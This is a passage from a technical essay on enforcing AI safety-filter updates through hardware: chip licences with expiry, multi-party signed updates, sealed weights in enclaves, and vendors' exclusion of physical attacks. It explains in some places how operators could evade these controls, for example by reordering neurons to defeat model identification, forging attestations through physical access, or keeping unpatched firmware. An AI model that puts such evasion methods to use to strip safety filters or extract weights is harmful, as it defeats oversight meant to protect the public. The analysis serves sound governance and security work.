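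Using flexHEG to keep a safety filter up to date extends this design. Petrie and colleagues describe something similar called "controlled deployment", in which a model leaves the device only in encrypted form and runs only on approved devices with set safeguards. But this is a sealed model with stronger hardware around it, so it doesn't cover weights that anyone can download. They acknowledge that people can fine-tune or merge unencrypted weights on other machines.

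### What the chip would have to recognise

If a rule required filter 1.4 for model 1.0 and its derivatives, the guarantee processor would have to determine whether the chip is running a language model or a weather simulation, whether the model belongs to this family, and whether every answer goes through the filter.

Detecting that chips are running a language model may be feasible. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests looking at power consumption, memory use and communication between chips. But these signs can be misleading, and an operator could keep altering the program until it passed the check. When many chips share the work, each one viewed alone may seem to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication.

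Identifying the model is harder. A list of hashes would miss every derivative. Comparing the weights would catch some lightly altered copies, but an operator could evade this check by reordering a model's neurons and their connections, which changes the order of the numbers in the file but not the model's answers.

Whoever writes the rule would then have to decide whether a chip may run a model that matches nothing on the list. Allowing it would let anyone escape the rule by making a derivative, but forbidding it would also stop a hospital from running its own fine-tuned model and a student from running a first experiment.

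A better rule might require the filter for every large language model. With a text filter, the chip wouldn't need to recognise derivatives. Petrie and Aarne describe a method for building checks into the only software that can use the chip, and this method might be adapted to enforce the rule. Researchers would then have to do all their work through that approved software.

The processor would also need proof that the filter had checked the answer, even if the filter ran on another chip. The AI chip often outputs token numbers, which something has to turn back into text before a filter can judge it. The three reports don't explain how to do any of this for a safety filter.

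### A certificate check in NVIDIA's software

A 2026 forum post, *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?*, proposes a simpler check, in which a graphics processor would refuse to load a model without a valid safety certificate. The check would be part of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its processors.

The post compares this with the certificates that websites use to show that they encrypt visitors' data. Nobody knows how to certify that a model is safe, so the post's author suggests certifying that it is unmodified. This would block models stripped of their refusals, but also harmless derivatives. To limit the damage, the author would apply the rule only to models judged dangerously powerful.

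Unlike a browser's certificate check, which protects the user and so gives them good reason to leave it on, the check in CUDA would work against the machine's owner. The owner could try to keep an older version of CUDA, though the author expects the most powerful models to run efficiently only on newer processors that need recent versions. Petrie and Aarne consider software easy to modify or replace. They have more confidence in *firmware*, the low-level code inside a device, because many chips run only firmware signed by the manufacturer.

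One person who replied to the post also wanted the check in the hardware, as in Apple's chips, which block software that Apple hasn't signed. The reply said some NVIDIA processors already support remote attestation, but cited an expert's view that it probably hasn't had much testing. The author had built a proof of concept using AMD's enclave technology, because CUDA's source code is closed, and considered the economic incentives a bigger obstacle than the engineering, since NVIDIA has little reason to limit what its customers can run.

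The proposal has no procedure for updates. An original model with a flaw in its trained refusals would keep its certificate, unless the certificate expired or someone could withdraw it.

### Passing an update with three keys out of five

Whoever can change a chip's rules has considerable power over its owner. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose *k-of-n* approval, in which a chip accepts an update only if at least *k* of *n* named parties have signed it. The guarantee processor hashes the new firmware and checks the signatures one by one, ignoring unknown signers and repeat signatures, and accepts the update once it has counted *k* valid ones. The scheme also needs the rollback protection described earlier.

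The Update Framework can also require several keys, but one developer may hold them all. Here the keys would belong to parties that may not trust each other. Suppose the five key holders are the model's developer, a chip maker, a government safety institute, a hospital association and a civil liberties group, and that an update needs three signatures. Any three of them can make filter 1.4 compulsory even if the other two refuse, and any three can block it by refusing to sign.

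In general, blocking an update takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) gives the number as *n* − *k*, which is one too few.

| Signatures needed | Refusals or lost keys that block an update | Stolen keys that allow a hostile update |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 5 |

The number of signatures required can depend on the change. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring a large majority to replace the whole system and a smaller one to change a setting within a fixed range. For example, raising the version floor from 1.3 to 1.4 might require three signatures, while installing new firmware might require four.

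An update can also change the approval rule, which is useful if a key holder closes down and has to be replaced. But if three signatures were enough to change the rule, three holders could remove the other two and take permanent control. A change to the rule should therefore need more signatures than an ordinary patch, and so should all new firmware, since it could contain new approval code. The lower threshold is safe only for files that the firmware reads but doesn't run, such as a written policy or a version number.

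### Why the licence has to expire

Petrie and Aarne point out that attestation lets operators install updates when they like, because the report shows which version they are running. Forcing operators to adopt a new filter takes more than voluntary updates, because an operator who never installs it can carry on as before.

A chip with an expiring licence stops unless it receives a new licence, so its owner gains nothing by blocking messages. Sending a command to stop would not help because, as Petrie and colleagues point out, the owner controls what reaches the device and could block the command.

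Suppose a chip has a 90-day licence with a version floor of 1.3. When the key holders raise the floor to 1.4, every new licence requires filter 1.4. The operator can keep running the chip until the old licence expires, but the guarantee processor will not let it run under a new licence until filter 1.4 is in place. The licence and the filter can arrive on a memory stick, so the chip doesn't need an internet connection.

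Periodic renewal dates back at least to the *flex HEGs memo* (2024), which describes firmware that the device renews through regular broadcast updates signed by several parties. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a version in which an expired licence may slow the chip down instead of stopping it.

When a chip licence expires, the operator may lose everything that runs on the chip, including work unrelated to language models, whereas the expiry of a lease on sealed weights removes only one model.

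Petrie and colleagues also describe a voluntary version, the *binding commitment*. Owners place their own chips under a rule for a fixed period, cannot withdraw early, and can prove this to others. The company that supplies the school's homework assistant could commit its chips to the current filter for a school year. Unlike ordinary attestation, this would give the school a guarantee about the coming months, but only for the chips the company had committed.

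### How long an old filter survives

A new version floor takes effect gradually. Suppose operators renew 90-day licences on the day they expire, and that these days are spread evenly over the calendar. When the floor rises, one chip has a single day left, another has 89, and the average is 45. The share of chips that can still run the old filter after *t* days is

$$1 - \frac{t}{90}.$$

Two thirds can therefore still use filter 1.3 after 30 days and one third after 60. After 90 days, none can.

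A shorter licence reduces the delay but requires more renewals:

| Licence length | Longest an old filter can last | Average | Renewals per day for 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 90 days | 45 days | About 1,100 |
| 30 days | 30 days | 15 days | About 3,300 |
| 7 days | 7 days | 3.5 days | About 14,300 |
| 1 day | 1 day | Half a day | 100,000 |

The averages are optimistic, because a sensible operator won't wait until the last day to renew. If he renews a 90-day licence every 60 days, to leave a month for dealing with problems, he always has between 30 and 90 days left, or 60 on average. A hostile operator who knows when the floor will rise can renew the day before and keep the old filter for nearly the full 90 days. The key holders could raise the floor without warning, but then willing operators whose licences were about to expire would have no time to test the new filter.

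These figures exclude the time needed to build and test the patch and collect the signatures. For a serious flaw, 90 days is a long time. Aarne and Petrie suggest starting with licence-like expiry periods of about a month while the firmware is new. They would lengthen the period as the firmware became more reliable, and shorten it again if AI began to change too fast.

Frequent renewal is hardest on operators who keep their machines offline for security. Petrie and Aarne suggest a *data diode*, a link that carries data in only one direction. Licences could then come in automatically every day without giving anyone a way to take data out.

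Like the leases on sealed weights, licences depend on a clock that the owner can't turn back. The chip could count its own working cycles instead, but then an owner could make a licence last longer by leaving the chip idle. A 90-day licence would last 270 days on a chip that ran one day in three. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring usage reports to deal with this, but that would sacrifice some privacy. A secure clock with its own battery seems the better choice.

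### How long new chips take to replace old ones

Petrie and Aarne estimate that chip makers would need one to four years to add flexHEG hardware to all the leading designs. Older chips would then remain useful for developing the most advanced models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, based on figures from the research institute Epoch AI. The whole transition would therefore take 3.7 to 7.9 years. If manufacturers started work in January 2027, it would end between September 2030 and late 2034.

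The wait would be longer for safety patches, because these figures describe when old chips stop being useful at the frontier of AI development, and a chip too old for that can still run a downloaded model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) likewise expects older chips with few or no guarantees to stay in use for years, and treats flexHEG as one layer of protection among several.

Adding parts to existing servers would be faster. Petrie and Aarne think a project costing $10 million to $100 million could have a working system in use within two to four years, using new firmware or added components, if integration proved easy. They favour putting the guarantee processor on the network card, because data passing between servers already goes through the card and operators can replace it. Their estimates for the separate parts of the project add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years. An earlier estimate,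 which *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites, was that convincing prototypes would take about 18 months of concerted effort.

The flexHEG prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention measures a chip's power consumption in fine detail. Those measurements could help distinguish kinds of work, but confirming that filter 1.4 has checked an answer would take much more.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that checks on the AI chip itself will probably have security flaws that nobody can repair, especially if the checks are complex, unless governments and companies make a major effort that might include replacing millions of chips. It suggests separate hardware for verification. Unrepairable flaws would be a serious problem for safety filters, since recognising a model and its filter is a complex check.

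### The Chip Security Act

Petrie and colleagues expected American export controls to create demand for security features that flexHEG could build on. The Chip Security Act, a bill against smuggling AI chips to China, was a step in that direction. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

The committee's version of the Chip Security Act doesn't force companies to build in location tracking or remote shutdown. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the bill's definition of a "chip security mechanism", which includes periodic inspections as well as software, firmware and hardware. The government would have up to a year after the bill became law to require such a mechanism for exported chips.

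An industry association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor, said that NVIDIA staff had privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

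Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that, by early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the measure to the annual defence bill, which still had to pass. The measure concerns where chips are located. It could lead manufacturers to add hardware that a licence scheme might later use, but it would not require anyone to install a safety filter.

### Who could switch off the chips

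Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a licence needed for all use of a chip amounts to a remote off-switch. To protect private life, Aarne and Petrie would put enforcement only on specialised AI chips, never on personal communication devices. They think consumer graphics cards could probably be exempt.

That exemption would also help hostile operators. Llama-2-7B fits on a gaming card with 16 GB of memory, so the man who wanted instructions for poisons could run a stripped model of that size at home without a licence. Extending the rule to gaming cards would eventually reach him, but it would also put an off-switch in millions of private computers.

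Dalrymple originally imagined a device that enforced its rules without reporting to anyone, so that no authority would know who owned it or where it was. Petrie and colleagues consider this unrealistic for early versions. Inspectors would have to visit the devices until the hardware was proven, so they would need a register of owners and locations.

On the concentration of power, Aarne and Petrie concede that a worldwide scheme would have "significant potential for abuse". As a safeguard, they prefer to require every major state's signature for a new rule. Licences could instead require a signature from any one of several states, so that no single government could shut down another country's chips. The drawback for safety updates is that one lenient government could keep issuing licences for filter 1.3 after the others had stopped.

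They also consider a *ratchet*, under which rules can only become looser. Owners would never face a harsher rule, but nobody could make them install a stricter filter.

Their more general defence is that governments would accept flexHEG only if they believed AI was about as dangerous as nuclear weapons, in which case they would impose some kind of control anyway. FlexHEG could make that control more private and spread it among several states. This argument is reasonable for the most dangerous models but much weaker for routine filter updates, where the danger may not justify a means of switching off other people's computers.

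If licences also need signatures from three of the five key holders, as updates do, three who refuse to sign can eventually stop every chip. Aarne and Petrie would let a smaller group, or even a single signer, extend licences for the existing version. But a single signer could then secretly extend filter 1.3 for its own data centres while everyone else moved to 1.4. Requiring a majority for extensions would make this harder, and so would keeping each signer's key in a device that numbers everything it signs. Neither measure would help if most of the key holders had closed down.

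### Rules that nobody can revoke

Aarne and Petrie propose a *baseline ruleset*, which they compare to a bill of rights, to limit what the key holders can take away. If a licence expires, the chip falls back on these permanent permissions instead of stopping. The baseline might allow any work on a small group of chips with a slow outside connection, or particular models that the authorities have approved as safe. Aarne and Petrie also describe a version in which the chip keeps working at reduced speed.

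A generous baseline protects owners from outages and abuse, but it weakens forced updates. If the baseline allowed any work on a single chip, anyone could run gpt-oss-120b without a filter on a high-end processor, even after the licence expired. Owners would have little protection under a baseline that allowed almost nothing. Petrie and Aarne don't say where the limit should be.

A permanent rule can also make mistakes permanent. Petrie and Aarne warn that a security flaw in the baseline might be impossible to patch without the owner's cooperation, because the baseline removes the power to change it by force. Approving a particular model has the same problem, since people may discover its dangers long after release. If the baseline had included model 1.0 with filter 1.3, an owner could keep using that filter, with its gap in Portuguese, for as long as the chip worked.

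## Running safety code on hardware the developer does not own

Attestation, sealed weights and chip licences all depend on a processor holding secrets that its owner can't read. The company behind the school's homework assistant can prove that it runs filter 1.4 only because it can't read the signing key inside its server. With that key, the company could sign a false report, and a key server that accepted the report would send the company the key to a sealed model.

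### From the chip maker's keys to the casing

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) traces this trust to secret numbers that the chip maker burns into each chip at the factory. The chip derives a private signing key from these numbers, and the maker publishes a certificate for the matching public key. The other links in the chain of trust depend on these keys.

| Link | What the developer relies on | If it fails |
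|---|---|---|
| The maker's certification keys | Only the maker can vouch for a chip | Whoever has the keys can pass off any computer as an enclave |
| The secrets in each chip | Nobody can read them, including the owner | The owner can sign false reports in that chip's name |
| Closed firmware | It measures software correctly and keeps the owner out | A report can be wrong although its signature is genuine |
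| Enclave software | It always applies the filter and never writes the weights outside | The operator avoids the filter or copies the weights, and the measurement still matches |
| Graphics processor | It guards the weights while using them | The weights are exposed even if the main processor is sound |
| Clock | The owner can't turn it back | Leases and licences never run out, so an old filter keeps working |
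| Casing | Nobody attaches equipment to the circuits | Any of the secrets above may be exposed |

If a chip maker's certification key leaks, reports from every chip certified with it become untrustworthy. A secret leaked from one chip lets an attacker forge only that chip's reports. But if a key server accepts any genuine chip, one forged report can be enough to get the key to a sealed model.

Outsiders know least about the firmware, because chip makers keep the lowest layers closed and nobody else can rebuild them from source. Trask and colleagues accept this because these companies already sign the attestation reports, and because all customers get identical firmware, which an operator can't vary for one victim. According to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), only one component of the enclave system on NVIDIA's graphics processors, a driver module, is open source. The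 researchers pieced the rest together from scattered documents and experiments, and made reasoned guesses about the parts they couldn't test.

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes the usual safeguard, in which the processor runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. The hardware's owner therefore can't substitute other firmware, but nobody outside NVIDIA can easily check the firmware NVIDIA signs.

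Weights sealed inside a graphics processor are also unencrypted in its memory. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) points out that the enclave only controls who may read that memory. The processor reads the weights constantly while it writes an answer, and decrypting them each time would make it far too slow. Anyone who got past the access controls could therefore read the weights. The paper's own software scatters them around the memory so that a raw copy is hard to reassemble. The paper describes this as a way to make an attack harder, and doesn't claim that it keeps the weights secret.

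### What Intel, AMD and NVIDIA exclude

A chip maker publishes a *threat model*, which lists the attacks that a product should withstand. The threat models for current enclaves exclude many of the attacks an owner could carry out with physical access to the machine.

Intel acknowledges that attackers who can attach equipment between the processor and its memory can attack data protected by SGX, its older enclave technology, including the keys that sign attestation reports. Intel's memory encryption gives only limited secrecy against these attackers and doesn't stop them from altering data or replaying old data. Intel considers such attacks outside the protection it offers and doesn't plan to list them in the public catalogue of security flaws. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) acknowledges that researchers had extended the attacks to newer memory and recent server chips, including the Xeon 6, and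 leaves the company's position unchanged.

AMD also considers physical attacks on SEV-SNP, its enclave technology for servers, to be out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no fix for this reason. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives the same answer to a separate report.

NVIDIA's documents are harder to reconcile. Nertney and Mandakolathur count "basic" physical attacks as in scope and "sophisticated" ones as out of scope. They promise that attackers can't extract data or code by attaching equipment to the memory connections. But their design also needs an Intel or AMD processor and relies on the processor's maker to protect its memory, and Intel and AMD both treat this kind of attack as out of scope. In a newer guide to running proprietary models on customers' machines, last updated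 in June 2026, NVIDIA lists physical attacks among the things its enclaves do not protect against, without separating basic from sophisticated ones.

Research since 2025 has shown that someone with physical access to a machine can forge attestations. Austgen, Vilardell and Juels (2026) mention such findings in *Crossroads* and use enclaves only as an optional extra layer in their system for moving digital assets between blockchains.

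All three companies also either exclude the case where an owner switches the machine off or can't prevent it. That matters to a hospital that needs the model, but it doesn't undermine a safety filter, because a machine that is off can't answer requests about poisons.

The exclusions for physical attacks matter more. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that an enclave must include protection against physical attacks to meet the two highest security levels in a RAND report on protecting the weights of dangerous models. According to the vendors' own documents, a standard enclave doesn't meet that requirement unless someone adds protection around it.

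### An owner with a reason to attack

These exclusions are easier to defend in the setting where enclaves are mainly used. Suppose a hospital sends patient records to an enclave at a large cloud company. The hospital worries about hackers and dishonest employees. The company has guards and cameras, and its interests mostly match the hospital's, because it would lose many customers if people learned that it had opened its own servers to read medical records.

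Trask and colleagues rely on this when they argue that a cloud company and a chip maker would have to conspire to break an enclave's guarantees. The argument is sound for software attacks. But they also state that a company that physically inspected the memory would learn nothing, and Intel and AMD do not now promise that much. An owner with the right equipment and skill may be able to break the guarantees without the chip maker's help.

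When a sealed model runs on the operator's premises, the enclave is meant to restrain the same person who controls physical access to it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list several guarantees that the "service provider" has to give, including that nobody has extracted the hardware's signing key. Their definition of a service provider covers a customer's own server room as well as a cloud. In the customer's server room, the guarantee would come from the operator, who may want to remove the filter. He can attack the hardware in private for as long as he likes, and nobody loses trust in him if he succeeds.

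*New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) quotes a security specialist named Moore, who was surprised that Intel and AMD would declare physical access "out of scope when it's the entire point." That is too harsh for enclaves in general, because it is still valuable to keep out a cloud company's software and remote administrators. But it is a fair criticism of anyone who promises the same protection when the enclave is in a stranger's house.

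### One machine or every machine

An operator who defeats the hardware's protections can run the model without its filter on his own machine or copy the decrypted weights, and the two have very different results.

The developer can recover if a single chip sends false reports, because the harm comes from one machine and its operator still needs new keys from the developer whenever a lease runs out. If the developer learns which chip is responsible, it can refuse to send that chip any more keys.

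Recovery is impossible once someone has copied the weights. The copy runs on any ordinary computer with enough memory, and the person who made it can upload it to a file-sharing site the same evening. The model is then an open-weight model, with the same drawbacks for patching as gpt-oss-120b.

The difference grows with the number of machines. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that the operator of any given machine defeats its hardware, and that the operators act independently. The figure is invented, but it shows how the two risks scale:

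| Machines running the sealed model | Machines with a bypassed filter, on average per year | Chance that at least one copy of the weights escapes in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 10 | Over 99.9% |

In the last row, 99.99% of the machines still run the current filter, but the weights have almost certainly leaked. Hardware that is good enough to keep filters current on many machines may therefore be far too weak to keep the weights secret on the same machines. A developer who sends a sealed model to 100,000 strangers should expect the weights to leak, and should decide before release whether that would be acceptable.

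Real operators aren't equally capable, so the best-equipped one matters more than the average. A government laboratory that obtains one machine may have a much better chance of succeeding than the other 99,999 owners combined.

### What vendors can repair

An enclave can need patches just as the safety filter inside it does. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes a flaw that could let someone with physical access run their own code on the chip's security processor. AMD considered this outside its threat model but released firmware fixes as an extra precaution. The fixes for its server chips came out in November and December 2025, and AMD published the notice in August 2026.

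Operators may not install new firmware when it is released. The travel agency that forgot its filter has probably forgotten its firmware too, and a hostile operator will keep the old version on purpose. A key server can handle both cases by setting a version floor for firmware as well. Trask and colleagues explain that the chip ties its firmware versions to the key that signs its reports, so a machine can't report a newer version than it has.

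A minimum firmware version can also miss a repair that doesn't change the version number, as with the security versions described earlier. In AMD's update for its EPYC 7003 server chips, the boot loader kept its old version number. AMD lists a status bit alongside the server fixes. A verifier can presumably use it to tell repaired machines from unrepaired ones, but whoever writes the key server's rules has to know to check it.

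Other flaws need changes to the program inside the enclave. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) addresses researchers' report that a malicious cloud host could infer sensitive data from Intel's newer enclaves through a *side channel*, an indirect clue such as timing that reveals something about protected data. Intel says programmers can prevent this by following its guidance. A safety scheme would then need a new version of the enclave program, a new measurement and a higher floor.

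If a secret has leaked from a chip, an update can't make it secret again. The maker can revoke that chip's certificate, or the developer can set its own key server to refuse the chip, but someone has to discover the leak first, and the thief has no reason to disclose it. Revoking a maker's certification key would be much more disruptive, because it would lock out every honest operator whose chips depended on it.

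Owners can leave their machines unpatched, and this has already caused trouble. In August 2024 a researcher claimed to have extracted SGX's root keys. Intel (2024) replied that the people involved had physical access to machines that lacked its latest fixes and a recommended protection against rewriting the firmware, and had used flaws dating as far back as 2017. This reply is more reassuring to a cloud customer whose provider maintains its servers than to the publisher of a sealed model, since a hostile operator can buy an old server and leave it unpatched. Requiring a minimum firmware version would normally exclude that server, but an owner who had extracted the chip's root keys might be able to sign a false report of its version.

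The remaining weaknesses need new chips:

- **Intel** offers a mode on its 5th-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors that checks whether anyone has altered the memory, which helps against one of the physical attacks. Its October 2025 notice lists the same two generations among those exposed to another.
- **AMD** treats side channels as out of scope, but AMD's *SNPeek* points customers to features in its newer Zen 5 processors.
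- **NVIDIA** left the traffic between graphics processors unencrypted in eight-processor Hopper servers, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur, and encrypts it in Blackwell. Its latest system, Vera Rubin, extends the enclave across a whole rack of 72 processors, according to NVIDIA.

These improvements are real, but operators must buy new equipment to get them. A developer who requires them excludes everyone with older servers, including many universities.

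### Seals, sensors and lists of known machines

Since the chip makers exclude physical attacks, the developer has to rely on the enclosure around the chip. A *tamper-evident* enclosure shows that someone has opened it, for example through a broken seal. A *tamper-responsive* enclosure has sensors that trigger a response, usually erasing the keys. The flexHEG device described earlier is tamper-responsive.

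A seal reveals tampering only when someone inspects it. If an inspector comes every 90 days, an operator can open the machine the day after a visit and have almost three months before anyone notices. This may be tolerable if the operator only bypasses the filter, because the inspector will find the broken seal and the developer can cut off the machine. But if the operator has copied the weights, the copies can still be used elsewhere after the machine is cut off.

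Sensors can erase the keys before copying starts, so they suit sealed weights better. They have to surround the main processor, the graphics processors, their memory and the connections between them, because the weights pass through all of these. If the keys remain in the machine when it is off, the sensors need a battery. A technician replacing a broken fan could cause the keys to be erased, and so could a false alarm, leaving a hospital without its model until the developer approves the machine again. The developer can make the sensors less sensitive, but then a patient attacker has a better chance. No enclosure is certain to stop every attacker, and an attacker who can buy several identical machines can practise on them.

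It also helps to know where the machines are, because an ordinary attestation report shows that a chip is genuine but not whether it is in a guarded data centre or a garage. Intel suggests that owners prove which machines they control by showing which machine certificates they hold. A developer could then keep a list of approved machines and refuse keys to all others, much as Apple keeps a record of every Google machine in Private Cloud Compute. A secret taken from a second-hand server could not be used to obtain keys, because that server isn't on the list.

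The list doesn't protect the approved machines from their own operators. Meta faced a similar limit with the enclaves it uses for WhatsApp. According to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, Meta said its added protections would stop an attacker from impersonating its servers, but it didn't dispute that physical access could still expose secrets in an AMD enclave. Blocking impersonation may prevent most of the harm for a messaging service, but the secrets in a sealed model's enclave are the weights themselves, so an operator with physical access could still expose what the enclave is meant to protect.

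Contracts can also discourage tampering and leaks. A developer can require inspections, forbid the customer to open the machine and demand a large payment if the weights leak. It could also give each customer a copy with its own fingerprints, like those in OML 1.0, to help trace a leak to its source. A company with assets and a reputation to protect will take these terms seriously, but a criminal using a false name won't, and a foreign intelligence service may be beyond the reach of any court.

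These measures make the model much less open. To run it, operators would have to identify themselves, register their machines, admit inspectors and perhaps pay a deposit. These requirements are normal for a bank buying commercial software but would exclude most students and hobbyists, and probably most small clinics in poorer countries.

### A cloud, a server room and a home computer

How much these defences achieve depends on who can touch the machine.

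| | Vetted cloud | Customer's own server room | Home computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has physical access | Staff of a company with many other customers | The customer's staff and contractors | The operator, with nobody watching |
| Suitable hardware | Available from the large providers | Available in recent servers | Rare |
| Extra physical protection | Guards, cameras and outside audits | Seals, sensors and inspections, if the contract requires them | Almost none |
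| How a patch arrives | The company running the service installs it | Over the network, or by hand if the site is offline | The owner installs it |
| Main danger | A dishonest employee or a government order | An insider, or the customer itself | The owner |
| What a developer could reasonably send | Models whose escape would be serious | Sealed models for identified customers under contract | Models whose weights it could afford to lose |

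Trask and colleagues' trial is an example of the first setting. They ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google model, in an NVIDIA enclave on Google's cloud, so that outside evaluators could test it while keeping their questions secret and Google could keep the weights secret. They acknowledge that Google's services signed and checked the attestation report, and that the evaluators couldn't inspect all of Google's code. The evaluators therefore had to trust Google to some extent. The trial was a weak test of how well the enclave protects weights, because Google owned the weights and also ran the data center.

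Companies already sell models for the second setting. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, Dell and SpaceXAI use NVIDIA's enclaves to protect models on customers' premises, and Deepgram and Fortanix do so for speech software. Google Distributed Cloud is the clearest case for judging updates. It runs Google's software, including Gemini, at the customer's site. Gemini isn't an open model, but Google must keep the weights from a customer who has the machine, as the publisher of a sealed model would.

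### How Gemini runs on a customer's premises

Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud comes in a version that connects to the internet and an *air-gapped* version that doesn't. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* describes the connected version as running on dedicated hardware that Google manages. This version protects the weights with encrypted virtual machines and SGX attestation. The air-gapped version runs on purpose-built hardware from Google, according to Sambi (2026), who leads the product. Google Cloud says customers can also buy suitable NVIDIA systems through their usual suppliers.

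In April 2026 the computing company Cirrascale began offering Gemini as a disconnected appliance. *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) describes a Google-certified Dell machine with eight NVIDIA graphics processors. Cirrascale says the machine keeps the model only in memory, never on a hard drive, and turns itself off if it detects an intrusion, which erases the model. The strength of this simple tamper response depends on which intrusions the machine detects, and a customer or developer would need independent tests to judge that.

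Intel acknowledges that SGX's signing keys are exposed to physical attackers. The connected version therefore relies partly on an attestation system that Intel does not claim will withstand physical attacks, which a customer holding the machine is well placed to attempt. The arrangement still seems reasonable for the typical buyer, a government department or regulated company that has signed a contract and would have much to lose, and Google may add physical protections of its own. The protection would be much weaker if anyone could order the machine anonymously.

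Updating a connected site is fairly simple. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Google Distributed Cloud has "zero-touch updates", meaning the customer doesn't have to do anything. If Google replaced a safety filter this way, the new one would reach even customers who neglect updates.

A disconnected site can't download updates, so someone has to carry each one in. It is unclear how Google arranges this for Gemini, or how soon a corrected filter would arrive. Suppose a technician visits every 30 days, and the customer tests each update for two weeks before using it. A corrected filter would then take between 14 and 44 days to come into use, depending on how long it waits for the next visit. For a serious flaw, the developer could send someone at once, but the customer would still have to let that person in.

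Enforcing a new version floor there also requires a lease, which the customer renews with each update. This conflicts with the reliability many buyers want from a disconnected system. Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* promises high availability for "disconnected, mission critical workloads", but a military hospital's model would stop working if a courier delivered the update after the lease expired.

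A model that exists only in memory is lost in a power cut, so the machine must reload it from an encrypted copy. If the decryption key is on the site, the model can restart without anyone's permission, possibly with the old filter. If someone has to bring the key, the developer can insist on the new filter, but every power cut could stop the model for days. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the key on the site in a separate protected device that allows restarts for a fixed period and then requires an update. That device would need its own tamper protection and a secure clock.

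### The home computer

Most home computers can't run such a model. Intel announced in 2022 that it would drop SGX from personal processors and keep it only in its Xeon server line (Michaud, Ramezanian and colleagues, 2025, *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer*). The Blackwell products that NVIDIA names as supporting enclaves are a professional workstation card and two data-centre systems, not gaming cards.

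New gaming hardware with enclaves would let more people run sealed models, but owners would still have unsupervised physical access to their machines. Someone who wanted instructions for poisons could open the machine at home, and a developer has no practical way to inspect millions of homes. That person probably lacks the skill to extract the weights, so the enclave might well keep the filter on their machine. But the developer would also be trusting every other buyer, any one of whom could publish the weights for that person to download.
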